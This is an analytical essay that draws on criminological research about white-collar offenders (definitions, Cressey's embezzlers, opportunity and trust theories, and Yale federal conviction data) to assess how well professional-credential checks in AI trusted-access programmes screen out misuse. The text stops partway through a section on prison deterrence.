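# What research on white-collar offenders implies for screening AI misuse by trusted professionals

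## White-collar crime and access to AI by status

White-collar crime is illegal activity for gain that works by deception or abuse of trust, usually through a job, such as embezzlement, false accounting, bribery or price-fixing. The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the term in 1939, and criminologists have studied offenders ever since. Their work is relevant to AI policy because some AI companies give stronger or less restricted models to people who can show that they are professionals with a legitimate use for them. These people have a good deal in common with white-collar offenders, including a job and a qualification.

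An accountant might ask an ordinary chatbot for invoices from a nonexistent supplier, with a logo and tax number, and then approve them for payment. A security researcher might send an AI company proof of employment, get access to a model that will hunt for software flaws without refusing, and use it on the network of a company she has never worked for.

The accountant needs very little from AI, because faking paperwork was already easy. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has replaced templates from dubious websites as the most common way to fake an expense receipt. The accountant cannot do without her position, which gives her the authority to approve a payment, knowledge of which sums draw a second look, and a boss who trusts her. Criminologists call this opportunity, meaning the access, knowledge and lack of oversight that make an offence possible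 in a given post. Her offence is position-limited misuse, which is harm that requires a certain job but only an ordinary AI account.

The researcher's offence is capability-limited misuse, meaning harm that requires AI help the provider refuses to ordinary accounts. Her job gives her access to the model but not to the stranger's network. So a provider that reserves its strongest model for verified professionals can affect what the researcher does, but its decisions don't affect the accountant's access to her chatbot.

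Whether a restricted model gives offenders a new ability or only helps them do more, faster, depends on the tools and skills they already have. The Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* notes that many open-source and black-market tools lack the guardrails of consumer products. Some offenders don't need AI at all. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, three men with careers in cybersecurity used BlackCat ransomware to attack American companies between April and November 2023, and extorted about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim. AI played no part in the attacks. A restricted model might help people like these carry out more attacks, or faster ones, but they can already carry them out without it.

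### Two definitions

In *White-Collar Criminality* (1940), the printed version of his 1939 address, Sutherland argued that other criminologists were wrong to blame crime on poverty, and that they did so because they took their data from police, courts and prisons. Less than two percent of the people who entered prison in a year came from the upper class. But businessmen and doctors who broke the law mostly faced civil suits, inspectors and commissions, so the data left them out. By "white-collar" he meant "respected" and "looked up to", and in his 1949 book he defined white-collar crime as a crime committed by "a person of respectability and ..." in the course of an occupation.

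Herbert Edelhertz, who had run the fraud section of the Justice Department's criminal division, thought this far too narrow. In *The Nature, Impact and Prosecution of White-Collar Crime*, Edelhertz (1970) defined white-collar crime as an illegal act "committed by nonphysical means and by concealment ..." to get money, property or some advantage, or to avoid losing them. Under this definition, the offender can be the head of a bank, one of its tellers, or a destitute man on a poverty programme who puts invented workers on the payroll and pockets their wages. Edelhertz also wanted to count false personal tax returns and planned bankruptcies, which Sutherland had discussed but left out of his definition.

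In 1996, about fifteen specialists met in West Virginia to settle the argument. *Definitional Dilemma* (Helmkamp, Ball and Townsend, 1996) printed their papers and discussions. Jay Albanese, on Edelhertz's side, asked why tax fraud on a company's behalf should count as white-collar crime when the same person's fraud on his own return does not. James Coleman answered that the idea's force came entirely from its challenge to the powerful, and that it would be empty without high status. The group eventually agreed on a definition that restored "high or respectable social status".

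Coleman's argument is reasonable if the aim is to study power. Uhl (2022), in *Carceral Experiences of White-Collar Offenders*, adds the practical reason that courts sentence many more petty fraudsters than corrupt politicians, so a sample selected by offence consists mostly of petty fraudsters. That is a serious defect for Uhl, who wanted to study mayors and senators in prison.

Sutherland's definition can't be used to judge a check on status, though, because it includes only high-status offenders. Suppose courts convict 200 people of fraud in a year, and 20 of them hold senior posts. Under Sutherland's definition, only those 20 count, so every offender in the sample has high status by definition, and a researcher who reports this as a discovery has found nothing new. Under Edelhertz's definition, all 200 count and a tenth of them are senior, which is informative because the share could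 have been different.

An AI provider still needs the base rate, which is the share of a whole group, before any screening, who will offend. That can't be calculated from a list of offenders alone, however carefully the offence is defined. Suppose the 20 come from 1,000 people in senior posts and the other 180 from 9,000 in junior ones. Then both groups offend at the same rate, 2 percent, and seniority doesn't help predict who will offend.

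The choice of definition also changes results. Galvin (2020), in *Substance or Semantics?*, sorted one set of American federal cases by five working definitions and reproduced most of the field's contradictory findings on sentencing just by switching between them. The useful definition here is therefore the broad one, which leaves out status so that it can be measured separately. Status means a person's standing as shown by job, rank, employer, education or licence.

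Sutherland's definition also requires that the crime happen in the course of the offender's occupation. The accountant's crime meets this requirement. The security researcher's attack on a stranger does not, or does so only on a loose reading, although it clearly fits Edelhertz's definition. Much of what criminologists know concerns people who abused their positions, so it applies more directly to the accountant than to the researcher.

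### Occupational, corporate and regulatory offences

In 1973 the criminologists Marshall Clinard and Richard Quinney proposed replacing the term "white-collar crime" with "occupational crime", which people commit for their own benefit, and "corporate crime", which they commit for their company's benefit. Coleman and others prefer to treat these as two types of white-collar crime.

In an occupational offence, the employee acts for personal gain. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a site manager at a business in Evansville put through 13 fraudulent invoices for $87,356.31, entered fake inventory to hide them, and spent the money on herself. Employers' investigators use the term "occupational fraud" for this kind of offence, in which employees enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources or assets. In a corporate offence, the act serves the employer, at least in part. Sutherland's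 examples include the insurance companies that bribed Tom Pendergast, the political boss of Kansas City. Pendergast was found guilty of leaving $315,000 of bribes off his tax return, but nobody prosecuted the insurers.

A regulatory offence is a breach of the rules that govern a business or profession, and it often leads to a fine or the loss of a licence rather than a criminal trial. Sutherland's example is fee-splitting, in which a surgeon pays part of the fee to the doctor who referred the patient, so patients go to the surgeon who pays the most. Many states had a law against it, and it broke the conditions of admission to medicine in every state. This category overlaps with the other two because it is defined by who enforces the rule, not by who gains. For example, a car maker that advertises a false interest rate commits both a corporate and a regulatory offence. Some white-collar crime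 involves no job, and Schell (2006) puts it in a separate category in *White-Collar Crime*.

The distinction between occupational and corporate offences matters when someone asks an employer to vouch for an applicant. The employer is the victim of occupational offences, so it has good reason to look for them, but it profits from corporate ones. Its assurance that an employee needs a powerful model for legitimate work is therefore some evidence against occupational misuse, but much weaker evidence against corporate misuse.

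### What a check can establish

A trusted access programme is an AI provider's scheme that gives verified users stronger models or fewer refusals. The argument for one starts from dual-use requests, which serve legitimate and harmful ends alike. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to slip past the immune system. A provider with only the words to go on must answer both or refuse both, and anyone can lie in a chat about their reasons. Wybitul proposes that providers refuse such questions by default and then open categories of answers to people with the right credentials: an ID check for gene-editing protocols, say, and a biosafety certificate for the viral proteins. This is status-based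 access control. It lets people use a restricted capability because of who they are shown to be, and not because of what they ask for. (Real programmes have their own rules, and some look at requests as well.)

"Who they are" covers three things. The simplest is identity, meaning that a passport is genuine and belongs to the person holding it. Wybitul estimates that checking this costs under two dollars a user, and doesn't expect it to reveal anyone's intentions. The check is useful because it leaves a trail for investigators and deters some people from misuse.

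Role is the job or licence a person holds. A letter from an employer or a biosafety certificate shows that somebody judged the person competent, or at least hired them, but it can go out of date soon after the provider sees it.

Conduct covers what a person has done, as shown by criminal records, disciplinary findings and dismissals, and what they are doing now, which the provider can see in its own logs of the account's requests. If those requests turn bad, the provider can tighten the account's limits.

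One of the three ransomware attackers of 2023 worked for an incident response company, which businesses call in after a break-in. If he had applied for a model restricted to security professionals, he would have passed both an identity check and a role check and looked close to an ideal applicant. The only problem was his conduct at the time. An older record can matter as well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Twice-Convicted Accountant Is Sentenced For Embezzling More Than $1.1 Million From Employer* concerns a woman whose profession would have satisfied any role check. If her convictions came before she took that job, her employer would have learned more from a search of court records than from her CV.

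### Who turns up in the evidence

Checking status may stop the misuse that matters, or it may shift the risk to insiders, who have legitimate access and could abuse it. To tell which, we need some idea of how often respectable people offend and whether anything visible in advance identifies those who will. Several kinds of research bear on these questions, but each leaves some people out.

Court records include only offenders who were reported, charged and convicted. Sutherland looked at a short series of embezzlements known to a surety company, which insures employers against dishonest staff, and found that 90 percent were not prosecuted because a trial would have interfered with recovering the money. Edelhertz describes offences that victims never even notice. For example, a businessman short of cash writes cheques back and forth between his own accounts at several banks, uses the money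 for a season before the cheques are finally covered, and then repays it. The banks have lent him money without knowing it, so nobody complains.

Employers' case files include some people who never went to court, but again only those who were caught. Registers of licensed professions list every member, honest ones included, so researchers can calculate a rate of misconduct. They record only misconduct that reached the regulator, however, and omit people outside the profession. Experiments can detect cheating that no authority would have found, though the stakes are small, and a volunteer who lies for a few dollars is quite different from an embezzler. Cases of betrayal in secret services and high-security laboratories involve people who had passed demanding checks, but these cases are few and become public only after something has gone wrong. AI companies' misuse reports cover only the accounts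 the companies noticed.

Sutherland mentions one attempt to get around this problem. Several Chicago banks gave every employee a lie detector test and found that 20 percent had stolen bank property, with confessions in almost all cases. The figure deserves little weight because lie detectors are unreliable and the banks were not chosen at random. But testing everyone was the right idea, and later researchers have rarely had the chance to do it. *Crime* (2001), in the International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences, describes the field as "born of selection bias" and adds that, for lack of data, the same bias now threatens the field's own work.

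High-status offenders are also especially likely to be missing from the data. Sutherland thought that respectable offenders escaped the criminal courts largely because judges and legislators respected them. Uhl notes that higher-status defendants who are convicted are especially likely to get a suspended sentence, so studies of prisoners tend to miss them too. These gaps distort the research and weaken any check of an applicant's past conduct, because both rely on the same records. If an employer lets an embezzler go quietly in return for repaying the money, no criminologist will count him, and his record will be clean when he applies for access to a restricted model.

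## Theories of why trusted people offend

An AI provider that checks credentials assumes that people who hold them are less likely to abuse a restricted model, or would do less harm if they did. Whether this is right depends on why trusted people offend. Criminologists have studied this question since the 1940s and still disagree, but most of their theories imply that a credential is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

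### The problem that cannot be shared

Donald Cressey, an American sociologist who began his research under Sutherland, spent two years asking prisoners how they had come to embezzle. *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (Cressey, 1952) reports on about 125 of them, held in Illinois, California and Indiana, and his book *Other People's Money* (1953) draws on the same interviews. He chose prisoners who had accepted a position of trust in good faith and later committed a crime by violating it, whatever the charge. These included nearly everyone convicted of embezzlement and some forgers and confidence men, but not people who had taken a job in order to steal.

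Cressey concluded that trusted people violate that trust when they believe they have a financial problem they cannot share, see that they can secretly solve it by abusing their position, and already have a way of describing the act that lets them keep thinking of themselves as trustworthy.

Suppose the accountant with the nonexistent supplier has run up a gambling debt. She could ask her brother for a loan or her employer for an advance, but either would mean admitting to the gambling, which she badly wants to avoid. *Share Trading, Fraud and the Crash of 1929* adds that such secrecy isolates people from anyone who could give them dispassionate advice. She knows the payments system and realises she could use it to clear the debt without telling anyone. She still hesitates because she thinks of herself as honest, until she tells herself that she is only borrowing the money. Cressey called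 such a statement a verbalisation. It comes before the theft, and he thought the theft would not happen without it.

Cressey found that violators hadn't needed to learn their techniques from other criminals, because ordinary knowledge from their jobs was enough. All but one of the prisoners said that anyone in the same job could have done it as easily. The exception claimed to have invented his method, but people in similar jobs were using it all over the United States. One accountant said that his degree course had taught him how to embezzle by teaching him how to detect embezzlement. He compared himself to a doctor, who learns in ordinary medical training how to perform an abortion, legal or illegal. Skill mattered mostly for hiding the theft afterwards.

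Cressey interviewed only offenders, but such a sample can still test a claim that some condition is necessary for a crime. Michael Benson, Tamara Madensen and John Eck explain why in a chapter of Simpson and Weisburd's *The Criminology of White-Collar Crime* (2009). An offender who lacked the condition counts against the claim, and honest people are irrelevant to the test. Klenowski and Copes's *Looking Back at Other People's Money* (2013) used interviews with 25 men in federal prison for occupational crimes, and about half of them mentioned no unshareable problem. The evidence for self-justification was much stronger, although prisoners explaining themselves years later are poor witnesses to what they were thinking beforehand. Because both studies covered only offenders, neither can show how many honest clerks also have a secret debt, access to money and a ready excuse.

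Fraud examiners now use a simplified version of Cressey's sentence, the "fraud triangle". *Categories of white-collar offenders based on the theory of convenience* (Gottschalk and Hamerton, 2024) lists its sides as incentives and pressures, opportunities, and attitudes and rationalisation. Cressey specified a problem that the person can't confess to, but in the triangle any pressure counts. This may be an improvement, given what Klenowski and Copes found, but it means that the condition also describes most honest employees. Cressey's second condition was something the offender had noticed, whereas an auditor can find an "opportunity" that nobody has ever thought of using. "Rationalisation" commonly means an excuse made up after the offence, while Cressey meant one that came before it. The triangle also omits his restriction to people who took the job in good faith, so an investigator can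 apply it to a planned theft.

Later writers have added factors to the fraud triangle. Dote-Pardo, Severino-González and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime*, describe a diamond that adds capability, a pentagon that adds arrogance, and a hexagon that adds collusion. The diamond is awkward for anyone who screens by credential, because a credential more or less certifies capability, which the diamond treats as a contributor to fraud.

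On Cressey's account, checking credentials does nothing to lower the risk from people who apply in good faith, because the problem that leads them to offend arises after the check, and their training has already given them the skill. A provider would learn more from a change in a user's finances than from her diploma, but an unshareable problem is by definition one she is hiding. Cressey's theory doesn't cover people who apply intending to cheat, and a check on role may well stop some of them.

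### Where the excuses come from

In his own theory, differential association, Sutherland argued that people learn crime from other people, the way they learn anything else. They learn how to commit it, and they also learn what he called definitions, which are views of a law as something to obey or ignore. A person becomes criminal after meeting more definitions that favour breaking the law than oppose it. Contacts that are earlier, longer, more frequent or more intense count for more.

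Cressey, citing cases that Sutherland collected, describes trades in which a newcomer either accepts a crooked practice or loses out to competitors who have accepted it. But Cressey found little sign of such influence when he asked imprisoned embezzlers where they had got the idea that "borrowing" was all right. He put the question in at least four ways, and in at least 80 percent of cases neither he nor the prisoner could identify a source. The prisoners pointed instead to commonly held ideas, such as the notion that cheating a large, impersonal corporation isn't really a crime. Nobody had recruited them or taught them a thieves' slang, and they didn't need another embezzler's permission to start.

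For comparison, Cressey quotes an anthropologist on Burmese fishermen whose Buddhism forbade them to take life. The fishermen said they merely put the fish on the bank to dry after a long soak in the river, and that if the fish were foolish enough to die there, the fish were to blame.

Cressey decided that nobody could count a person's contacts with good and bad definitions, so the theory could not predict who would violate a trust. He suggested dropping the ratio and looking for the particular phrases that offenders apply to themselves. Later figures also suggest that having criminal friends or relatives is a poor warning sign of white-collar crime. In the research review *White Collar Criminals*, Alalehto (2015) reports that 6 to 10 percent of white-collar offenders had a criminal relative or friend, against 18 to 20 percent of street offenders.

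If people do learn these definitions at work, a credential is mainly evidence of whom the holder has worked with, which can count for or against them. Fee-splitting was a habit of licensed surgeons, so someone with a medical licence would have been more likely than most people to learn it. Similarly, a letter from a company where everyone bends a particular rule would identify someone likely to have learned to bend it. The theory gives no reason to treat all credentials alike, and a provider would want to know how a profession or firm behaves before accepting its credentials.

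Psychologists have since studied the excuses themselves. Dote-Pardo and colleagues reviewed 107 studies published between 1975 and 2026, and the mechanisms studied most often were failures of moral self-regulation and traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Those failures include moral disengagement, in which people switch off the guilt they would normally feel, and ethical fading, in which they stop seeing the moral side of a decision and treat it as purely a business matter. Being studied most often doesn't make these mechanisms the most important, and the evidence is incomplete. Experiments show that ordinary people cheat when they can still think well of themselves, but they rarely involve real corporate offenders. Studies of real executives usually infer a bias such as overconfidence from behaviour without measuring it.

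Professionals may be especially good at excusing their own offenses. According to Shover and Hunter (2010), in *Blue-Collar, White-Collar*, privileged offenders are adept at presenting themselves as victims of unreasonable laws that hamper their work. A security researcher who breaks into a stranger's network, for example, might tell herself that she's improving its security and that the law was written by people who don't understand computers. Her professional standing would give her better excuses than an amateur has, but Shover and Hunter don't show that it makes her more likely to use them. A credential therefore probably leaves the risk unchanged or raises it a little.

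### Crimes that look like ordinary work

Cressey's prisoners said that anyone in their job could have done what they did. One school of criminologists starts from this claim and leaves motives aside. In the school's textbook, *White-Collar Crime: An Opportunity Perspective*, Benson and Simpson (2009) observe that people mostly protect themselves from crime by keeping offenders at a distance, with locks for example. Distance doesn't protect them from someone who is already inside. If a mechanic tells a customer that her brake pads are thin, she can't check whether this is true, and she pays because she fears an accident.

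Benson (2016), in *Situational Crime Prevention and White-Collar Crime*, distinguishes white-collar offences by three features. The offender has legitimate access to the target, is usually nowhere near the victim, and does something that looks legitimate.

In their chapter, Benson, Madensen and Eck adapt the theory of street crime to white-collar crime. An ordinary theft needs a motivated thief and something to steal in the same place, with nobody there who would step in. A hospital that overcharges an insurer never meets its victim, so they replace the place with a network, in this case the system for submitting claims. A hospital employee could still step in by threatening to blow the whistle, as could a reviewer at the insurer by comparing the charges with industry norms.

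On this view, offenders discover openings along the routes they use every day. For a doctor in private practice, these routes lead to hospitals, laboratories, drug companies and Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The authors expect crime to collect at an "edge", the point on a route where oversight stops or doesn't work. If regulators extend their oversight, the edge moves outwards and the doctor has to reach further, perhaps with an accomplice, so the authors expect less offending. Critics of this kind of prevention expect displacement, in which offenders respond to tighter control by moving to another place, method or regime. The moving edge is still a conjecture, which the chapter proposes testing with case studies.

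Medicaid fraud can take little effort. A doctor bills for a service that nobody performed, using the same electronic form he uses for honest claims. A computer checks that the charge is within the normal range and authorises the payment. The doctor may also feel that the programme underpays him. The weak point is that nobody asks the patient whether the service was performed. One proposed remedy is to ask the patients in a random sample of claims. Its proponents concede that this would be expensive, that doctors would resist it, and that its effect on fraud would need to be tested.

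Gottschalk and Hamerton's convenience theory adds that the opportunity to offend grows over time, as a person gains the right to make decisions, controls who knows what and discourages dissent. Their evidence is fifteen convicted bosses whom Gottschalk had written about in an earlier book, among them Bernard Kerik, a former police commissioner of New York City. These cases were hand-picked, so they can't test the theory, only illustrate it. Still, if the theory is right, a credential check at the start of an account takes place when the opportunity is smallest.

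An obvious objection to this work is that it largely ignores offenders and assumes that some will turn up, as Benson acknowledges. It can explain why doctors defraud Medicaid in ways that plumbers can't, but not why some doctors do it and others don't.

The prediction for screening is still fairly clear, and unfavourable. A credential does not change a person's motives, but it makes her dealings look routine. A verified security researcher who asks a model for a working attack on some software is doing what the provider expects. The equivalent of interviewing the patients would be to pick some of her sessions at random and ask the company whose network she was testing whether it had hired her.

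### Self-control and the long road to a good job

Benson and his co-authors set motive aside by borrowing Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi's distinction between a crime, which is an event, and criminality, which is a disposition. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), Gottfredson and Hirschi focused far more on the disposition. They argued that all crimes offer quick and easy rewards, and that the people who commit them have little self-control, a trait that forms in childhood and lasts. Low self-control also shows up in drinking, reckless driving and lost jobs, so the same theory should explain both burglars and embezzlers.

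Gottfredson and Hirschi attribute crime to low self-control, and they accepted the implication that white-collar offenders should be scarce. Well-paid work usually demands years of study, punctuality, and patience with dull tasks, and people who can't resist a quick reward mostly drop out along the way. Of the theories in this section, only this one clearly supports checking professional status. It also implies that a credential is better evidence of trustworthiness the more self-control it took to earn, so a medical licence that took a decade to earn should be good evidence, while an employment contract signed last month should be nearly worthless.

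The theory poorly fits the white-collar offenders researchers have studied. According to Alalehto, no more than 15 percent of them had a history of antisocial conduct, compared with almost half of street offenders. White-collar offenders behave much as non-offenders do, and some of their crimes require self-control. A price-fixing agreement, for example, can involve years of discreet meetings with no quick reward. The theory fits simple offences better. Alalehto notes that trouble adjusting at school or socially is especially common among people who commit cheque fraud, credit card fraud and similar offences, and that some white-collar offenders also have long criminal records.

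This evidence is still compatible with careers filtering out impulsive people. If they do, people in good jobs will have few conduct problems, and so will the offenders among them. But the figures undermine the idea that people who pass the filter and then offend do so because they lack self-control. That is worse for a provider than evidence against the filter would be, because the filter may work and may already have removed everyone it can by the time an applicant presents her licence.

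Researchers have to compare white-collar offenders with their honest colleagues, not with burglars, to find out whether anything remains to be screened for. Benson, Madensen and Eck mention one quantitative study that did so, by Judith Collins and Frank Schmidt in 1993, and call the personality differences it found "tantalizing". But a professional licence doesn't reveal how someone would score on a personality test. The wrong people may also get promoted. Dote-Pardo and colleagues cite research in which people with psychopathic traits reached management and then bullied their staff.

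### Trust and the people who guard it

Examiners, licensing boards and employers do the filtering in a professional's career, and the sociologist Susan Shapiro asked why anyone should trust them.

Shapiro had argued since *Thinking About White Collar Crime* (1980) that the term muddles the offender's rank with the method and the offence. Her best-known article, "Collaring the Crime, Not the Criminal" (1990), proposes separating them. Its central point is that white-collar criminals violate norms of trust, which lets them rob without violence and burgle without trespassing. Rank is relevant only because high-ranking people often hold positions of trust. Drawing on her research on securities fraud, Shapiro also disputed the common belief, shared by Sutherland, that courts are lenient with these offenders out of class sympathy. She attributed the leniency to the way the offences are organised,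 which makes them hard to police and awkward to punish.

*The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987) defines trust as a relationship rather than a feeling. A principal gives resources or authority to an agent, who is to act on the principal's behalf for some uncertain return. People do this because the agent knows more than they do, can be somewhere they can't, or can pool their money with other people's. Each of these reasons also gives the agent an opportunity for abuse. A saver who hires a fund manager for their expertise, for example, lacks the knowledge to judge the manager's decisions.

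People who know their agents personally can choose them on their record and punish them through gossip. But many agents are strangers, so principals rely on what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, such as licensing boards, auditors, insurers and firms that run background checks. She takes an early example from the German sociologist Max Weber. Some Protestant sects in America investigated a candidate's moral worth, put him on probation and voted before admitting him. Strangers in other towns would then give him credit because of his membership certificate. This was a form of status-based access control in which the congregation did the vetting that a verification company does today.

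Guardians are also agents. They know more than the people who rely on them, work out of sight, and can lie, take bribes or overlook their own conflicts of interest. Shapiro points to bond-rating firms, most of which collect their fees from the companies they rate. Licensing has another weakness, because it relies on members of a profession to recognise in newcomers the qualities they think they have themselves. When a guardian fails, people usually appoint another, which places still more trust in strangers. Several guardians may catch one another's mistakes, but they may also depend on one another, so that one failure causes others.

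In an access programme, the AI provider can easily end up relying on a verification company, which relies on a letter from an employer, who relied on a degree and a reference. Four organisations appear to have vouched for the applicant, but it is possible that none of them checked anything except the previous document.

Shapiro distinguishes the structural opportunity to abuse trust from the decision to seize it, and notes that neither economists nor sociologists had done much to explain the decision. She doesn't claim that people with credentials are worse than anyone else, and her theory can't identify which applicants will abuse trust. The theory does predict that harm per offence will rise with the amount of trust extended, because a single agent may hold the property of thousands of people who can't see what is happening. It also predicts that risk will rise wherever a credential replaces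 supervision. She describes controls for people already in post, including surprise inspections, staff rotation, and splitting a task so that no one person can complete it. These controls work equally well on licensed and unlicensed people.

### What the theories predict about credentials

None of these theorists had AI in mind, so the predictions below are inferences from their work. Each prediction compares someone with a credential to someone who has the same access but no credential.

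| Theory | Risk per person | Harm per offence |
|---|---|---|
| Cressey's unshareable problem | Unchanged | Higher, if professional skill keeps the offence hidden for longer |
| Differential association | Higher or lower, depending on the habits of the profession or firm | No clear prediction |
| Self-justification | Unchanged or slightly higher | No clear prediction |
| Opportunity perspective | Higher, because misuse looks like routine work | Higher, because discovery takes longer |
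| Self-control | Lower, if the credential took years of effort | No clear prediction |
| Shapiro on trust | Higher where the credential replaces supervision | Higher, in proportion to the trust extended |

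## Who is convicted: court records and criminal careers

If careers filter out people inclined to offend, white-collar convicts should be scarce, and most of them should look like other criminals. The fullest test in court records began at Yale University, where researchers assembled a sample of people convicted in American federal courts in the fiscal years 1976 to 1978. *White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers* (Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, 1993), a report to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the U.S. Department of Justice, traces what the same people did before and after those convictions.

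### The Yale sample

The Yale researchers selected people by offence, not rank, as Edelhertz would have done. They chose eight federal economic crimes that involved "some combination of fraud, deception, or collusion": bribery, bank embezzlement, antitrust violations such as price-fixing, false claims or statements, and four kinds of fraud, involving securities, credit, income tax, and the mail or telephone. They used seven court districts, centred on Los Angeles, Atlanta, Chicago, Baltimore, New York, Dallas and Seattle. They aimed to draw thirty convicted people at random for each offence in each district, and added every antitrust and securities offender in the country because there were so few. Their information came from pre-sentence reports, in which a probation officer describes a defendant's life and record to the judge.

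Because of the quotas, the sample has more price-fixers and fewer embezzlers than the courts do, so its overall percentages don't describe the average white-collar convict. Even so, most people in the sample held positions "neither far above nor far below the middle" of society, and their crimes didn't require high status.

The Yale team had collected little about earlier crimes, since everyone assumed that white-collar offenders got into trouble only once. Weisburd and colleagues therefore asked the FBI for each person's arrest record. After as many as three requests, about 30 percent of the records were still missing. The FBI was more likely to produce a record for someone with several earlier arrests or a prison sentence, and less likely to do so for a woman or an elderly man, so the 993 people who remained probably had somewhat worse criminal records than the full sample.

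Of those 993, 48.3 percent had more than one arrest on file by about 1990. Only about a third had been arrested before the white-collar offence, so screening them against FBI files just before the crime would have found nothing on most of them. The probation officers found earlier arrests for 43 percent because they also contacted local police, but the additional arrests were mostly for things like traffic violations, bad cheques and unpaid child support. Almost 90 percent of the ordinary thieves and forgers whom the Yale team studied for comparison had an earlier arrest.

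The repeat offenders divide almost evenly into people with two arrests, three to five, and six or more. The last group, 159 people or 16 percent of the sample, looked much like street criminals. They were first arrested at about 24 on average, compared with the early thirties for the other repeat offenders. Fewer than a third had worked steadily, and more than a quarter had a drug problem. People with two arrests were hard to tell apart from people with one.

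Education did little to distinguish people with a single arrest from repeat offenders. Among those with a single arrest, 13.9 percent had a college education, compared with 12.7 percent of repeat offenders. Owning a home, holding a steady job and staying married separated the two groups far better.

### Four types of offender

Weisburd and colleagues read the pre-sentence reports for motives and described four types of offender.

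Crisis responders break the law under financial or personal pressure, and resemble Cressey's embezzlers. One was a bank teller who took $1,200 when she and her husband faced eviction. Another was a minister whose non-profit was running out of money and who issued fraudulent securities to keep it going. Their lives were otherwise conventional, and the crime was out of character.

Opportunity takers are equally conventional but face no emergency. A post office clerk with eighteen years' service became a full-time stock trader during a boom, saw people around him getting rich through illegal trades, and joined in. A civic leader offered a tax agent a $600 bribe. A man who had helped fix the price of reinforcing steel told the court he thought he was just keeping up ordinary business contacts, but his probation officer didn't believe him.

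Opportunity seekers go looking for chances to offend, usually have a few arrests, and can be patient and well organised. One had an engineering degree and ran a fraudulent investment scheme from his home. He took $425,000 from 62 investors and sent them statements to keep them calm.

The deviance seekers fit the popular picture of a criminal, and their white-collar offence is part of a long and varied record. One man convicted of mail fraud had twelve arrests over 22 years, including for aggravated arson, a weapons offence and distributing cocaine.

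The categories are rough because they depend on probation officers' opinions and on explanations that defendants gave while hoping for a lighter sentence. The 1993 report also doesn't give the number of people in each. A later analysis by Nicole Leeper Piquero and Weisburd, summarised in *Developmental trajectories of offenders convicted of fraud* (Van der Geest, Weisburd and Blokland, 2017), found that over the twelve years after conviction, 71 percent of the sample had few or no arrests, 25 percent had occasional ones and 5 percent had many. Arrest counts can't separate crisis responders from opportunity takers, who differ only in motive.

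A criminal record check would do little against either of those two types, because they generally have no record until they commit the offence. Any record it does find may be irrelevant. One man in the antitrust group had been arrested for drunk driving three years earlier, which has no bearing on price-fixing. The deviance seekers are easy to find in the records, but few of them had steady work, so a check on role would already have turned many of them away.

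A record check is therefore most useful for screening opportunity seekers, who can hold a good job and may have some history of trouble. That history may not be criminal, though. The engineer's known trouble before his scheme was a civil violation for issuing securities without a permit, which a provider would have found only by searching regulators' files. Another man had been arrested for bank fraud and for practising law without being a lawyer, and he lied to his probation officer about his education. A provider could have exposed him by checking his qualifications with their supposed issuers.

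A clean record can also mislead. One man had a single arrest, for bribing an immigration official, but his probation officer noted a suspicion that he had been breaking the law for years. Another, a 19-year-old in a bank's mail room, had been arrested only for stealing $250,000 of securities and bonds, but his school had once suspended him for stealing cheques from other students' mail.

### Offence, rank and gender

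The average covers large differences between offences. Wheeler, Weisburd and colleagues (1988), in *White Collar Crimes and Criminals*, found a hierarchy in the Yale data, with antitrust and securities offenders mostly at the top, and bank embezzlers, credit fraudsters and people who made false claims mostly at the bottom. The table gives some of the figures that Weisburd and colleagues reprint.

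| Offence | Male | Owner or officer of a business | Median assets | Used their job in the crime | Earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 99% | 71% | $200,000 | 100% | 8% |
| Securities fraud | 98% | 68% | $57,500 | 97% | 25% |
| Income tax fraud | 94% | 33% | $49,500 | 15% | 37% |
| Bribery | 95% | 37% | $45,000 | 18% | 18% |
| Credit fraud | 85% | 32% | $7,000 | 48% | 46% |
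| False claims | 85% | 16% | $4,000 | 54% | 45% |
| Mail and wire fraud | 82% | 28% | $2,000 | 50% | 41% |
| Bank embezzlement | 55% | 16% | $2,000 | 95% | 22% |

The embezzlers were young, with an average age of 31. They had as little money as the mail fraudsters, but only about half as many had an earlier conviction. One plausible reason is that banks were already reluctant to hire people with records, so the employees who later stole had passed that check.

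Nearly everyone convicted of antitrust offences, securities fraud or bank embezzlement used their job to commit the crime. Between 8 and 25 percent of these offenders had earlier convictions, compared with more than 40 percent for credit fraud, false claims and mail fraud. Bribery doesn't fit this pattern, since few bribers used their job and few had earlier convictions. So criminal records were a weak guide to the crimes that depend most on the offender's position, like that of the accountant with the invented supplier.

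Rank largely determined which crimes a person could commit. Fixing prices requires some control over them, while a bank teller can steal from a cash drawer. Rank predicted much less well whether an offender would commit another crime. After Weisburd and colleagues controlled for other differences, neither social class nor years of education had a statistically significant effect on how soon a person reoffended.

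Gender partly follows the same pattern. Women made up 45 percent of the bank embezzlers and about 1 percent of the antitrust offenders, which probably reflects the jobs open to them in the 1970s. But a difference remains among people of similar rank, so opportunity can't be the whole explanation. The University of Oulu's *One in five executives of Finnish publicly traded companies* covers 2,201 chief executives and board members who served between 2000 and 2019. Women were 15.1 percent of the group and 5.1 percent of those with a criminal conviction, so they were a little under a third as likely as the men to have one. Most of these convictions were for traffic offences, so the comparison is better evidence about general law-breaking than about fraud.

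### Whether prison deters

About half of the Yale offenders received a prison sentence, which allowed Weisburd and colleagues to test whether prison discourages reoffending. Comparing the two halves directly would have been misleading, because judges send people with worse records to prison, and those people are more likely to reoffend anyway. So the researchers built a statistical model of how judges decided, using factors such as the offender's record and the seriousness of the crime. The model classified 72 percent of the sentences correctly. They used it to estimate each person's chance of prison, then compared people with similar chances who had and had not received a prison sentence.

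| Estimated chance of prison | Reoffended, prison sentence | Reoffended, no prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40%) | 30.8% | 26.5% |
| Moderate (40 to 60%) | 40.6% | 27.9% |
| High (over 60%) | 39.9% | 37.0% |

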